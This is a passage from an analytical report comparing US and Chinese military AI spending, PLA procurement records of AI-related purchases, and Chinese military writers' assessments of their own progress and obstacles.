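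Acharya and Arnold acknowledged these weaknesses. They rated the defense range "very low certainty", urged readers to take only orders of magnitude from their figures, and asked them not to cite the component figures on their own. They were more confident that the Chinese government was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. Its reported spending on all research was about $63 billion, so to spend that much on AI it would have had to neglect most other technologies or hide enormous sums. This is a strong argument against the $70 billion figure as other writers used it, but it doesn't refute Jamieson if she meant the whole market.

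Part of the confusion probably comes from Chinese announcements about "guidance funds", state-backed investment funds that put in some public money and try to attract much more from companies and private investors. Acharya and Arnold identified 48 with a plausible interest in AI and combined targets of $628 billion. They estimated that the funds had raised at most a third of this, would invest it over several years, and would put most of it into other technologies. On generous assumptions, $2 billion to $8 billion might have reached AI businesses in 2018, with only a fraction of that paying for research. Shanghai's AI fund began work with a tenth of its $15 billion target. *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019) also found it unclear how much of the planned money Chinese governments were spending.

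The Pentagon planned to spend $4 billion on AI in 2020, more than CSET's highest estimate of Chinese spending on defense AI research. MIT Technology Review concluded that the United States could be outspending China on military AI, then revised its article to be more cautious about the estimate of Chinese military spending.

### Adding up contracts

Two years later, other CSET researchers tried a different method in *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy 2021). They collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published between late March and the start of December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced equipment contracts, 18,354 of which were public. The goods ranged from toilet seats to combat drones.

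A search for 14 Chinese and English keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", found 523 contracts. The researchers removed 180 that had little to do with AI, including some for military education that matched the Chinese word for "learning". The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public contracts.

Most of the contracts were small. The 205 with a published price ranged from $1,300 for an alarm detection system to $3 million for a platform to manage drone data. They averaged about $240,000 and totaled about $49 million. Scaling that total up to all 343 contracts and a full year would give a little over $120 million.

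The study's yearly estimate is 13 times larger because Fedasiuk and colleagues calculated it from China's defense budget instead of the prices. They took the official 2021 budget, $209 billion, and assumed that 41 percent went to equipment, as in 2017, the last year with detailed figures. They then multiplied the resulting $86 billion by 1.9 percent and got $1.6 billion.

They called this a minimum because it leaves out research and because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. But 1.9 percent is AI's share of the number of contract notices, and its share of the money could be quite different. An alarm system and a much larger purchase each count as one notice. The $86 billion also covers warships and missiles, and small public contracts are a poor guide to spending on those. If AI contracts were smaller than the average equipment purchase, the true figure could be lower than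 the estimate.

The estimate also depends on which buyers are counted. State-owned companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded about four-fifths of the public contracts. About one in 20 contracts from the PLA's service branches involved AI. Applying that share to the same $86 billion would give $4.3 billion. The method supports an estimate in the low billions, as Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded, but not one as exact as $1.6 billion.

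### What the Pentagon counts as AI

The Pentagon publishes far more about its budget than China does, but its AI spending is still hard to isolate. CDO Magazine (2025) reported that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy for fiscal year 2026, the first time it had given them a dedicated budget line. About $12 billion of this was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and $1.2 billion was for software to connect systems. Only $200 million was for a category called AI and automation. However, Sherman (2025) reported that the autonomy funding was spread across 348 budget lines and that the total included remotely operated systems, which may use little AI or none.

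The Department of Defense requested $961.6 billion in total that year. The broad category was 1.4 percent of this, and the $200 million was 0.02 percent. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He estimates that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget, according to the summary of his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez. One percent would be almost $10 billion, so he is probably counting many of the drones. Scharre uses the figure to argue that the two countries are not in an arms race over spending. He sees an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military whose organization and culture can make better use of the technology.

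The 2027 request is much larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", out of a total defense request of $1.45 trillion:

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Drones, defenses against drones, and their logistics | $53.6 billion |
| AI infrastructure, mainly computing centers | $46.0 billion |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | $2.4 billion |
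| AI "pace setting projects" | $0.5 billion |

The last two items come to 0.2 percent of the defense request. Adding the computing centers raises the share to 3.4 percent, and adding the drones raises it to 7.1 percent. But the drone money includes $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, some of it for leased sites and containers. Software that lets autonomous systems work together accounts for $4.5 billion. The department also describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment, so it should not all be counted as one year's spending.

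It is also uncertain whether the Pentagon will get the money. All $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass separately from the regular defense budget. By June, senators doubted that it would pass, according to *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026). MeriTalk reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would "not be able to buy as much or move as fast" without the package.

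Senators included nearly $69 billion of the package in their version of the regular defense bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Of that, $9.4 billion was for missile defense. Even if all the rest went to AI and drones, more than $40 billion of the technology request would still depend on the separate law.

A sudden increase would also be hard to spend well. Most of the drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Working Group, a little-known office whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). American budget requests therefore warrant the same caution as the targets of Chinese guidance funds.

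### One comparison, worked several ways

The best figures for comparison are from around 2020. Fedasiuk and colleagues put the PLA's yearly AI spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. For the US military, they cited estimates of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems. They judged the two militaries' spending "likely on par".

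The low end of their range for China, $1.6 billion, is for equipment, while the high end, $2.7 billion, is CSET's earlier upper limit for research in 2018. A military that buys and develops AI pays for both, so it makes more sense to add the two figures than to treat them as the ends of a range.

The comparison depends heavily on whether drones are counted. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 121 of the 343 Chinese contracts. Without them, AI's share of the notices falls to 1.2 percent and the estimate of China's yearly spending falls to about $1.0 billion, in the middle of the American range for AI alone. When both countries' totals include drones and other autonomous systems, the estimate is $1.6 billion for China and $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion for the United States.

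The 2019 study converted Chinese figures at 6.9 yuan to the dollar. But wages are lower and many goods cost less in China, where a little over four yuan buys roughly what a dollar buys in the United States. Adjusting for this difference raises the Chinese figures by about 65 percent. The adjustment is reasonable for programmers' salaries but less so for imported chips, which low Chinese wages don't make cheaper. (A note in *Harnessed Lightning* says the yuan has four times the dollar's purchasing power, which appears to be a misreading of the same statistic.)

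| What the comparison includes | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI without drones, at market exchange rates | $1.0 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| AI without drones, adjusted for Chinese prices | $1.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| AI and drones, at market exchange rates | $1.6 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion |
| AI and drones, adjusted for Chinese prices | $2.6 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion |
| AI and drones, at market exchange rates, with CSET's 2018 range for Chinese defense research added | $1.9–4.3 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion |

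China spends more in the second row and the United States spends more in the third, although both rows describe the same two militaries. The last row is probably the fairest comparison, because the American figures already include research, but its range for China is too wide to show which country spent more.

Secret programs add more uncertainty. About a quarter of the records in the 2020 collection were classified. If secret purchases equaled the $1.6 billion estimate, the Chinese figure for AI and drones would double to $3.2 billion, well inside the American range. The United States has secret programs too, and the $2.4 billion it requested for "AI-enabled deterrence" in 2027 is more than the $1.6 billion estimate for the PLA.

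### What the totals are good for

CSET's estimates of China's total military AI spending cover 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released and before the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. Comparing them with the 2027 US budget request means comparing spending from different periods of AI development. Studies of PLA procurement records from 2023 and 2024 offer newer evidence, but they mainly deal with what the PLA orders and from whom.

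Although these totals are old, they make it very unlikely that the Chinese government was spending $70 billion a year on AI research, and they suggest that AI was a small part of the PLA's public purchasing in 2020. The mix of contracts also gives some indication of the PLA's priorities. Autonomous vehicles were the largest group, followed by intelligence and surveillance (63 contracts), maintenance and logistics (38), and information and electronic warfare (29).

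The totals are much less useful for judging how good the systems are or whether they have been fielded. In October 2020 the PLA's ground force ordered "drone swarm targets" for about $900,000. The price doesn't show whether the swarm could coordinate its movements, whether it was delivered, or whether soldiers learned anything from practising against it. Fedasiuk and colleagues found the word "intelligent" in nearly all the vehicle contracts, but couldn't tell what kind of intelligence the vehicles had or whether machine learning was involved.

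Spending is also a poor guide to which military is ahead. Scharre argues that finding the best ways to use a technology matters more than getting it first, and a large budget can pay for years of failed attempts. A small budget can understate a military's capabilities. Several leading Chinese language models, including DeepSeek's, are free for anyone to download. A PLA unit that runs one on servers it already owns may gain a useful tool without publishing a contract or adding to any spending estimate.

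## PLA procurement records

Procurement records are probably the most detailed public evidence of how the PLA is trying to use AI. A unit that needs a supplier usually has to describe what it wants, and other notices name the suppliers who won the work. A unit that downloads a free model, however, may leave no public trace. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul relied on procurement records when they argued in March 2026 that the PLA's strategy is working.

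### How the PLA publishes its purchases

In October 2005 the PLA opened a website for buying general supplies and promised "integrity, fairness and openness", according to Ma's *Military opens material procurement website* (2005). A site for weapons followed in January 2015, partly to help private companies enter the defense market, according to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. In August 2016 the PLA used the second site to publish equipment research projects for the first time. People's Daily Online's *China releases weaponry research project information* (2016) reported that the PLA published more than 800 projects, worth about $557 million in total, to encourage competition in a sector that had been closed.

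The PLA can publish several documents about one purchase. Beforehand, it may announce a planned purchase, invite tenders or ask for quotations. CSET's researchers call all of these requests for proposal. Afterwards, it may announce the winning bid and name up to three bidders. If it buys from a single supplier without competition, it may publish a sole-source notice instead.

Procurement requests have to be fairly specific, because a company that has never worked for the military can't bid until it knows what the military wants. This makes them better evidence of intentions than speeches are. An officer writing a tender has to make decisions, such as how many cameras to buy, that a general can avoid when calling for intelligentized warfare.

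The public notices omit classified purchases and reveal little about major weapons, which the PLA has usually bought from state arms companies without open competition. If one of these companies develops the AI for a new missile in its own laboratories, it may never publish a tender for the work. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military electronics company, has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, so it can do a lot of work in-house.

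The procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 that CSET studied are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual documents because they are sensitive, though the team invites readers to get in touch with questions. Other researchers therefore can't easily check the team's translation or interpretation of a particular request.

### Deciding what counts as AI

CSET used the same method for its studies of requests and awards. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, describe how they applied it to the awards:

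1. They searched the notices for a long list of Chinese terms, such as "neural network", "face recognition" and "swarm".
2. They checked the project titles of the matching notices against longer lists of AI-related and unrelated terms.
3. They gave each notice to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, and asked it whether the product was AI-related.
4. They accepted the answer if the title check and the model agreed. If not, a person read the notice and decided.

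This method is more careful than a keyword search alone, but its definition of "AI-related" is very broad. It covers anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that may support them, and the collection, processing or labeling of data. The list of AI-related title terms includes "server", "data", "simulation" and "experiment". The collection could easily include a unit's purchase of servers for a large database. Medical systems are the main exclusion, although the PLA has asked for language models to help in its hospitals.

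Datenna, a company that sells data on China, drew on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records going back to 2020 for *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025). Its narrower search, for two Chinese words meaning "smart" or "intelligent", flagged 1,617 tenders, while CSET found more than 9,000 requests in just two years. Datenna and CSET searched different collections using different terms, so neither total is a good measure of how much AI the PLA buys. For the same reason, comparing the 343 AI contracts in *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's study of 2020, with the 2,857 awards of 2023 and 2024 does not give a growth rate.

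### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

Probasco and colleagues used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly left robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies. They didn't count the requests in each category. Some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks, so they thought that counts could mislead. They did indicate roughly where requests were common:

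| Purpose | Examples of what the PLA wanted | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Forecasts of unrest and political tension from news and social media | Several requests for prediction |
| Targeting | Software to recognize objects in satellite images, radar data and video | Mostly for finding and tracking targets, with a few for assessing damage |
| Undersea detection | Recognition of submarines from sonar | Many |
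| Space | Calculation of satellites' orbits and orientation | Several for targeting, few for general monitoring |
| Influence operations | Tools to make and detect deepfakes | A number |
| Surveillance | Recognition of faces, vehicles and ways of walking | Many for faces |
| Networks and cyber | Detection of intruders, tracing of attacks | A number, though requests for routine network security seldom mentioned AI |

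Some of the requests are very detailed. In one, the PLA wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" built around a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Operators would be able to search the library by keyword or by describing an object or a person's behavior. They could then put a face from the library on someone in a video, or generate a new scene with sound. With the material already sorted, a propaganda unit could respond to an event much faster than if it had to find footage first. In another request, the PLA asked for four models to detect deepfakes and three sets of data to test them.

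Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. If it worked, a few operators could direct a large group of drones from far behind the front. The request does not show how autonomous the aircraft would be, or whether they could keep flying together if an enemy jammed their communications.

A third request was for a security system with over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. The order is large, but much of it resembles what a civilian airport might buy, and it is weaker evidence about the PLA's ability to fight than the drone request.

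It isn't always clear what a request was for, or whether it involved AI. The Chinese term for "target detection" can simply mean recognizing objects in an image, and Probasco and colleagues couldn't always tell whether an "algorithm" for tracking satellites used AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. When in doubt, they generally included the request. They also assumed that projects to map ocean temperature and salinity had a military or security purpose, because the PLA was the customer. The assumption is reasonable, but it means their finding of a strong focus on American submarines and satellites depends partly on their interpretation. The evidence is firmer for submarines, since the PLA also asked for AI to recognize underwater targets by sound and to help torpedoes home in on them.

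Probasco and colleagues describe small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, but don't publish averages for either. Of the 2,857 award notices, 2,090 listed a value, totaling $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The average in CSET's 2020 collection was about $240,000. Despite the differences in method, the typical public contract doesn't appear to have become much larger.

### Who won the contracts

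In the award notices, McFaul and colleagues found 3,789 organizations that had bid for AI-related work and 1,560 that had won at least one contract. They classified the 338 that had won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Known value | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
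| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Companies that reported no state ownership won about 48 percent of this group's contracts but only 26 percent of the known spending. State-owned companies won about 26 percent of the contracts (calculated from CSET's other figures) and 63 percent of the spending. Universities and research institutes won 26 percent of the contracts and 11 percent of the spending, though the latter is probably an underestimate because more than a third of their notices gave no price.

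The most successful suppliers were old partners of the PLA. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main network of research institutes, won 92 contracts, and CETC won 90. The "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry, won 114 between them. Civilian universities also won contracts. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software to generate virtual targets for drones.

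The only company outside the state sector to win as many as 20 contracts was iFlytek Digital, which supplied speech processing, translation and decision support. The word "private" fits some of these suppliers only loosely, including iFlytek Digital. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, a speech recognition company involved in government surveillance, and iFlytek executives were among the owners who took over. McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own accounts of their ownership, and acknowledge that many almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

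Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that won six contracts, has closer links to the state. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. Tengden also sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon, so newer suppliers can sometimes win more than small contracts.

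McFaul and colleagues compared how often each type of supplier won. Companies outside the state sector won 61 percent of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, and state-owned companies won 63 percent. They think this challenges the view that state-owned companies face little competition, at least for these contracts. But each notice names at most three bidders, so if a small company usually came fourth, most of its losses would go uncounted and its win rate would look too high. The collection also includes sole-source notices, for contracts awarded without competition.

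It is harder to tell whether newer companies are winning more of the PLA's AI contracts. CSET's study of contracts from 2020 had already found that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The total number of AI-related awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent. They could not compare the full years because a set of contracts from early 2023 is missing.

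### DeepSeek and Qwen in the notices

CSET's two collections end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous. The House committees' report of November 2026 includes more recent notices, but most of it is about American companies, such as Airbnb, using Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report* announcement, 2026). None of the five main findings the House Homeland Security Committee lists is about PLA procurement.

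The PLA notices are still useful. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) gives their dates and contents:

- In October 2024 the PLA wanted to run GLM, Zhipu's family of models, on a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support development work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen and two other families of Chinese models on an internal network with no internet connection, to write software and build AI agents.
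- In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, and separately sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records and clinical decisions.

The phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" come from the cyber range notice. ChinaTechNews reported that the PLA had used the models in such exercises, but according to IANS the notice only described a planned purchase, and the committees cited no real operation involving DeepSeek. The January notice connects the two models to a command system, but servers that can run a model could be meant for testing it, writing software or advising a commander.

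These notices also don't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba sold the PLA anything. Because the models are free to download, a contractor can install one without the developer's help or knowledge. American officials have used procurement records as evidence against DeepSeek itself. In December 2025 a group of House members asked the Pentagon to list it as a Chinese military company. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek* (2025), a State Department official had said that DeepSeek "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and had cited its appearance in more than 150 procurement records of the PLA and other bodies. Those records are good evidence that the PLA and others wanted the models, but they don't show that DeepSeek willingly helped.

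Unlike software, chips have to be physically acquired. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that PLA units and academies asked for specific models of advanced chips and computing equipment 540 times between 2019 and 2025.

### Is the PLA's approach working?

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue in *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the PLA is trying out existing AI in many areas at once rather than waiting for a breakthrough, betting that small improvements will add up. Short deadlines and low costs let it move quickly, and commercial companies give it access to new technology. Some projects will fail, but the PLA will learn from them, and this will keep the gap between the Chinese and American militaries narrow.

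The claim about breadth is well supported. Even if a generous definition doubled the number of requests, a stricter one would still leave thousands, ranging from sonar to satellites to propaganda. The claim about commercial companies is also well supported, although state-owned companies still get most of the money.

Many small requests could reflect rapid experimentation, but they could also come from hundreds of units and institutes buying what they want with little coordination. If the PLA is experimenting, someone has to compare the results and abandon the failures, and successful projects should lead to repeat orders, bigger contracts and the same software in several units.

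The public records show few signs that the PLA is turning small trials into large programs. More than 1,200 of the 1,560 winning organizations won only one contract, and the average price was about the same as in 2020. But McFaul and colleagues point out that companies that do well on public contracts may gain access to work that the PLA offers by invitation or without competition. Outsiders would not see a trial grow into a large program if the PLA kept that program secret.

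The budgets also look small partly because of what the PLA chooses to publish. If it keeps its largest contracts secret or awards them directly to state companies, the rest will look like small, separate projects whatever the strategy behind them. The research projects it published in 2016 averaged less than $700,000 each, so small sums were normal in its public notices before the current enthusiasm for AI.

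Short deadlines are also ambiguous, because they could point to either experiments or routine purchasing. Six months isn't long to develop a new system for finding submarines, but it is plenty of time to install cameras or adapt existing software. Probasco and colleagues found that the requirements for base security systems were "strikingly similar to one another", which makes those requests look more like routine purchasing. Many of the universities' contracts look more like experiments. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, won about $167,000 to develop a system in which people and AI would make decisions together. The PLA is probably doing both, but nobody has published a count of each.

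Many PLA requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the newest companies and works against rapid experimentation. Probasco and colleagues cite the PLA's requests for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023, as an exception. But an older company could bid and install DeepSeek's model, so these requests don't show that DeepSeek itself would have been allowed to bid.

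The weakest step in the argument is the claim that "the PLA is delivering". The article's first example is drone swarms that can identify, track and attack an enemy together, but the PLA is still developing them. In the *Wish List*, published the month before, the same three researchers wrote that they could not tell how far the PLA was succeeding in adopting these technologies, and they had no information about how well the systems performed in tests or in the field. The article mentions some AI in use, such as software that simulates battlefields for training, but doesn't show that it has made the PLA better at fighting.

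Cheap trials could teach the PLA a great deal, but only if units report failures honestly. A unit that buys a disappointing targeting system has to admit this to its superiors, and the PLA has a known problem with false reporting. Without honest reports, it could end up with a long list of prototypes wrongly recorded as successes.

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul acknowledge that the PLA lacks much of the specialized data needed to train military AI, such as the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons. They also write that the United States keeps critical advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. Bresnick had covered such difficulties in an earlier *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024). The 2026 article is more cautious than Shimabukuro's summary, in which the PLA's effort is already producing results at scale. Bresnick,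 Probasco and McFaul expect the outcome to depend on which military can expand its successful systems faster, and the procurement records don't establish which one can.

The records also do not show that the gap is narrow, because they cover only China. The article compares some Chinese requests with American programs, such as Replicator, the Pentagon's effort to acquire thousands of cheap drones. This is a fair way to compare what the two militaries want, but a Chinese request and an American program may be at very different stages.

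Neither of CSET's studies includes a matching set of American notices. The US government also publishes many of its requests and contract awards, so researchers could in principle assemble one. They would have to cover the same years, apply the same broad definition by counting American orders for servers, simulators and data processing, and leave out major weapons. The American total could be larger than the Chinese one. Without that comparison, researchers cannot tell whether 9,000 requests in two years is unusual for a large modern military.

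## What Chinese military writers say about their own progress

Procurement records show what the PLA wanted to buy, but seldom whether it worked. Chinese officers, engineers and professors write about that in newspapers, journals and textbooks, and they are often gloomier about the PLA than American reports are. Among Chinese specialists who discussed obstacles to military AI between 2020 and 2022, most thought the United States was ahead. Some of these specialists had a reason to run down their own side, and their articles are now roughly four to seven years old, so their view is weaker evidence than self-criticism usually is.

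### Which texts carry authority

The PLA has not published a doctrine on intelligentized warfare, so outsiders have to piece together its views from texts written for other purposes. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, called the writings of PLA theorists "not authoritative", but some Chinese texts carry more weight than others.

The Chinese government's defense white papers have the highest official standing. Mattis (2015) concedes in *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* that they may be propaganda but argues that useful propaganda has to contain some truth. He recommends them for learning the PLA's terms and policies but warns against relying on them to judge its capabilities. The 2019 white paper's statement that intelligent warfare was on the horizon is the government's view of the future and does not measure progress.

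Mattis judges other analysts partly by whether they prefer the textbook *The Science of Military Strategy* or *Unrestricted Warfare*. Thirty-five researchers at the Academy of Military Science, which reports to the Central Military Commission, produced the textbook in coordination with other parts of the PLA, while *Unrestricted Warfare* is two colonels' personal view of future war. A RAND team quoted by Taiwan in Perspective (2015) also considered three editions of the textbook authoritative.

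The PLA's National Defense University also publishes a textbook under the same title. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a core text for senior officers and reports that its August 2020 revision added material on intelligentization. The textbook is good evidence of what the PLA teaches its future generals about AI, but not of how well the AI works.

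The official weight of articles in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, is harder to judge. The leadership controls the paper, but its theory pages carry arguments by individual officers and scholars. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* cautions that officers who propose grand theories of information warfare often speak only for themselves, and the same is probably true of those who write about AI.

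Academic journals have the least official weight, and many contributors don't work for the PLA, but the journals contain the most technical detail. An engineer may describe exactly how a drone's data link fails, which no white paper would do.

### Reasons to exaggerate

The PLA has long studied its own weaknesses. Blasko (2008), in *The Pentagon-PLA Disconnect*, described an active program of self-evaluation, often with the US armed forces as the standard. In testimony to the USCC in 2019, Blasko, a retired US Army intelligence officer, advised readers to look for bad news within the "glowing prose" of official Chinese media. He noted that the bad news rarely appeared in English, and thought that units probably discussed such articles in compulsory political training. The intended readers are Chinese soldiers, which is a reason to take the bad news seriously. According to Blasko and Gunnell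 (2025), in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, Chinese leaders do not publicly show foreigners any doubts about the PLA's ability to win.

Even an author writing for Chinese readers can have something to gain from reporting a weakness. Bresnick describes an article in which the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry association wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones. He wanted the government to fund companies working on materials for better sensors. He may have been right about the sensors, but his industry would have received the money. Bresnick also cites engineers from a state laboratory for data links several times. They probably know better than most people where data links fail, but they also need money to fix them.

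Officers are more likely to have an incentive to overstate the PLA's progress than to understate it, as the PLA's trouble with false reporting suggests. Open criticism of the PLA can also damage a career.

The most believable admissions are dull, specific ones from people with little to promote. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy, for example, wrote that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Other units therefore couldn't use the data to train their systems.

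### How Chinese officials ranked their country in 2018

Gregory Allen, an American analyst, visited China four times in the second half of 2018, attending conferences and meeting diplomats, heads of military AI research organizations, think tank scholars and executives. He reported in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2019, that Chinese officials and companies believed they had largely closed the gap with the United States in AI research and commercial products. A Tsinghua University study described the two countries as "two giants" in a race. It ranked China first for AI papers, patents and venture capital, and second for the number of AI companies.

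The people Allen met were less confident in the foundations of this success. They most often named weaknesses in four areas: top researchers, technical standards, the software frameworks that developers build on, and chips. The Tsinghua study counted 977 top AI researchers in China, which ranked eighth in the world, and 5,518 in the United States.

In November 2018 Tan Tieniu, a senior official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave Chinese legislators much the same list, naming standards, software frameworks and chips. This makes it less likely that the earlier remarks were tailored to an American visitor.

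Military speakers did not claim to be level with the United States. At a defense conference in Beijing in October 2018, Major General Ding Xiangrong of the Central Military Commission's General Office said that China aimed to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers". He meant the armed forces as a whole, with AI as one means of catching up. Chinese speakers in 2018 thus placed their military some way behind America's, which does not contradict their view that the two countries were close in civilian AI.

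The next day Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the arms manufacturer Norinco, predicted at the conference that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and that no people would fight on future battlefields. In March 2026 Wang and colleagues observed that humans still operated most of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Zeng's forecast is better evidence of what his company hoped to sell than of what the PLA had.

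### Fifty-nine articles about obstacles

The most direct evidence of how Chinese specialists see the gap in military AI comes from Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. He searched CNKI, a Chinese academic database, for papers from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts contained both a term such as "artificial intelligence" and one such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". He screened the titles and abstracts of all the results, then read in full the 130 papers that dealt with military AI.

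Of the 59 papers that discussed obstacles, PLA authors wrote 20, people in the arms industry wrote 16 and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 came from elsewhere or gave no affiliation. So only about a third were clearly from inside the PLA. Their complaints covered most of what a military needs before it can use AI:

- Commanders might not trust a system that can't explain its recommendations, and might lose control of one that behaves unpredictably.
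- With no recent wars to draw on, the PLA lacks combat data. Its exercises are less intense than combat, and a system trained on them might behave differently in a war.
- Underwater sensors were too weak, and sensors at sea had trouble telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters.
- Data links struggled to carry enough video for real-time analysis, and an enemy could jam the links to drones. Long-range links under water were difficult or impossible.
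- An enemy could corrupt training data or even take over a system, perhaps without the PLA noticing.
- Without common standards, developers were building systems that might not work together. Testers also couldn't try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

Bresnick gives a table of examples about trust, but he doesn't count how many of the 59 papers raise each problem. Eight of the examples concern systems whose decisions can't be explained, four concern unpredictability, and three concern unreliability. Control and robustness have two each, and bias has one. These figures may reflect Bresnick's choice of examples as much as the Chinese writers' priorities.

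Bresnick also had to infer some of the complaints. Because criticism is risky for these writers, he treated a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA was weak in it. This is a sensible way to read them, but it can mislead, since engineers in a country that already led in drone swarms would also call for better ones.

Most of the writers believed that the United States was ahead in military AI, though Bresnick gives no number for this either. One paper from a Tsinghua laboratory called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, which Bresnick suspects is an overstatement. Several papers relied on publicly reported American tests, so they compared Chinese problems, some of which the writers may have known at first hand, with American successes that the Pentagon had chosen to publicize. American analysts risk the reverse mistake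 when they compare the Pentagon's problems with what China displays at an air show.

### A year of *PLA Daily*

For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned the military use of AI. Their topics included AI for military decisions (40 articles), unmanned weapons (27), influence over what people think and feel (14), and battlefield awareness (10). Because Takagi read every article, his collection doesn't favor pessimists, whereas Bresnick's 59 articles necessarily do.

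Takagi wanted to test a suspicion among some American experts that Chinese theorists overrate AI and overlook its weaknesses. Some articles seem to support this suspicion. One argument is that AI has a good chance of surpassing most commanders because it scored highly on the American bar exam and in a biology olympiad. But exam questions have agreed answers, and no enemy is trying to falsify them. Another argument is that AI might make many old problems of conventional war disappear, just as cars ended the problem of horse manure on London's streets by replacing horses.

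Other writers were far more cautious. They pointed out that intercepted messages don't come with labels for training AI, and that an enemy will mix false information with true. They also warned that a language model could give random answers about military subjects missing from its training data, that military operations might move faster than political leaders could follow, and that a crisis could get out of hand. Some insisted that humans would always decide who won.

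Takagi concludes that the PLA is well aware of these dangers, and even that its reforms may rest on an overestimate. He thinks the PLA is betting that AI will create new forms of war and that the PLA can design them before the United States does. He leaves open whether it will succeed. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet wrongly expected bombers to win wars by themselves. German officers were developing ideas for tank warfare in the same decade, when tanks were still primitive, and in 1940 they defeated France.

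Takagi's evidence supports a narrower conclusion. He shows that warnings appeared in the PLA's newspaper, but not that the people who decide what to buy took them seriously. He counts the uses of AI that the articles discussed but not the warnings, so it is unclear how common caution was. The bold predictions and the doubts may also have come from different people. (He is mistaken on one point of background: he writes that the 2017 party congress did not mention intelligentization, but Xi called for it there.)

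### The complaints of 2024 and 2025

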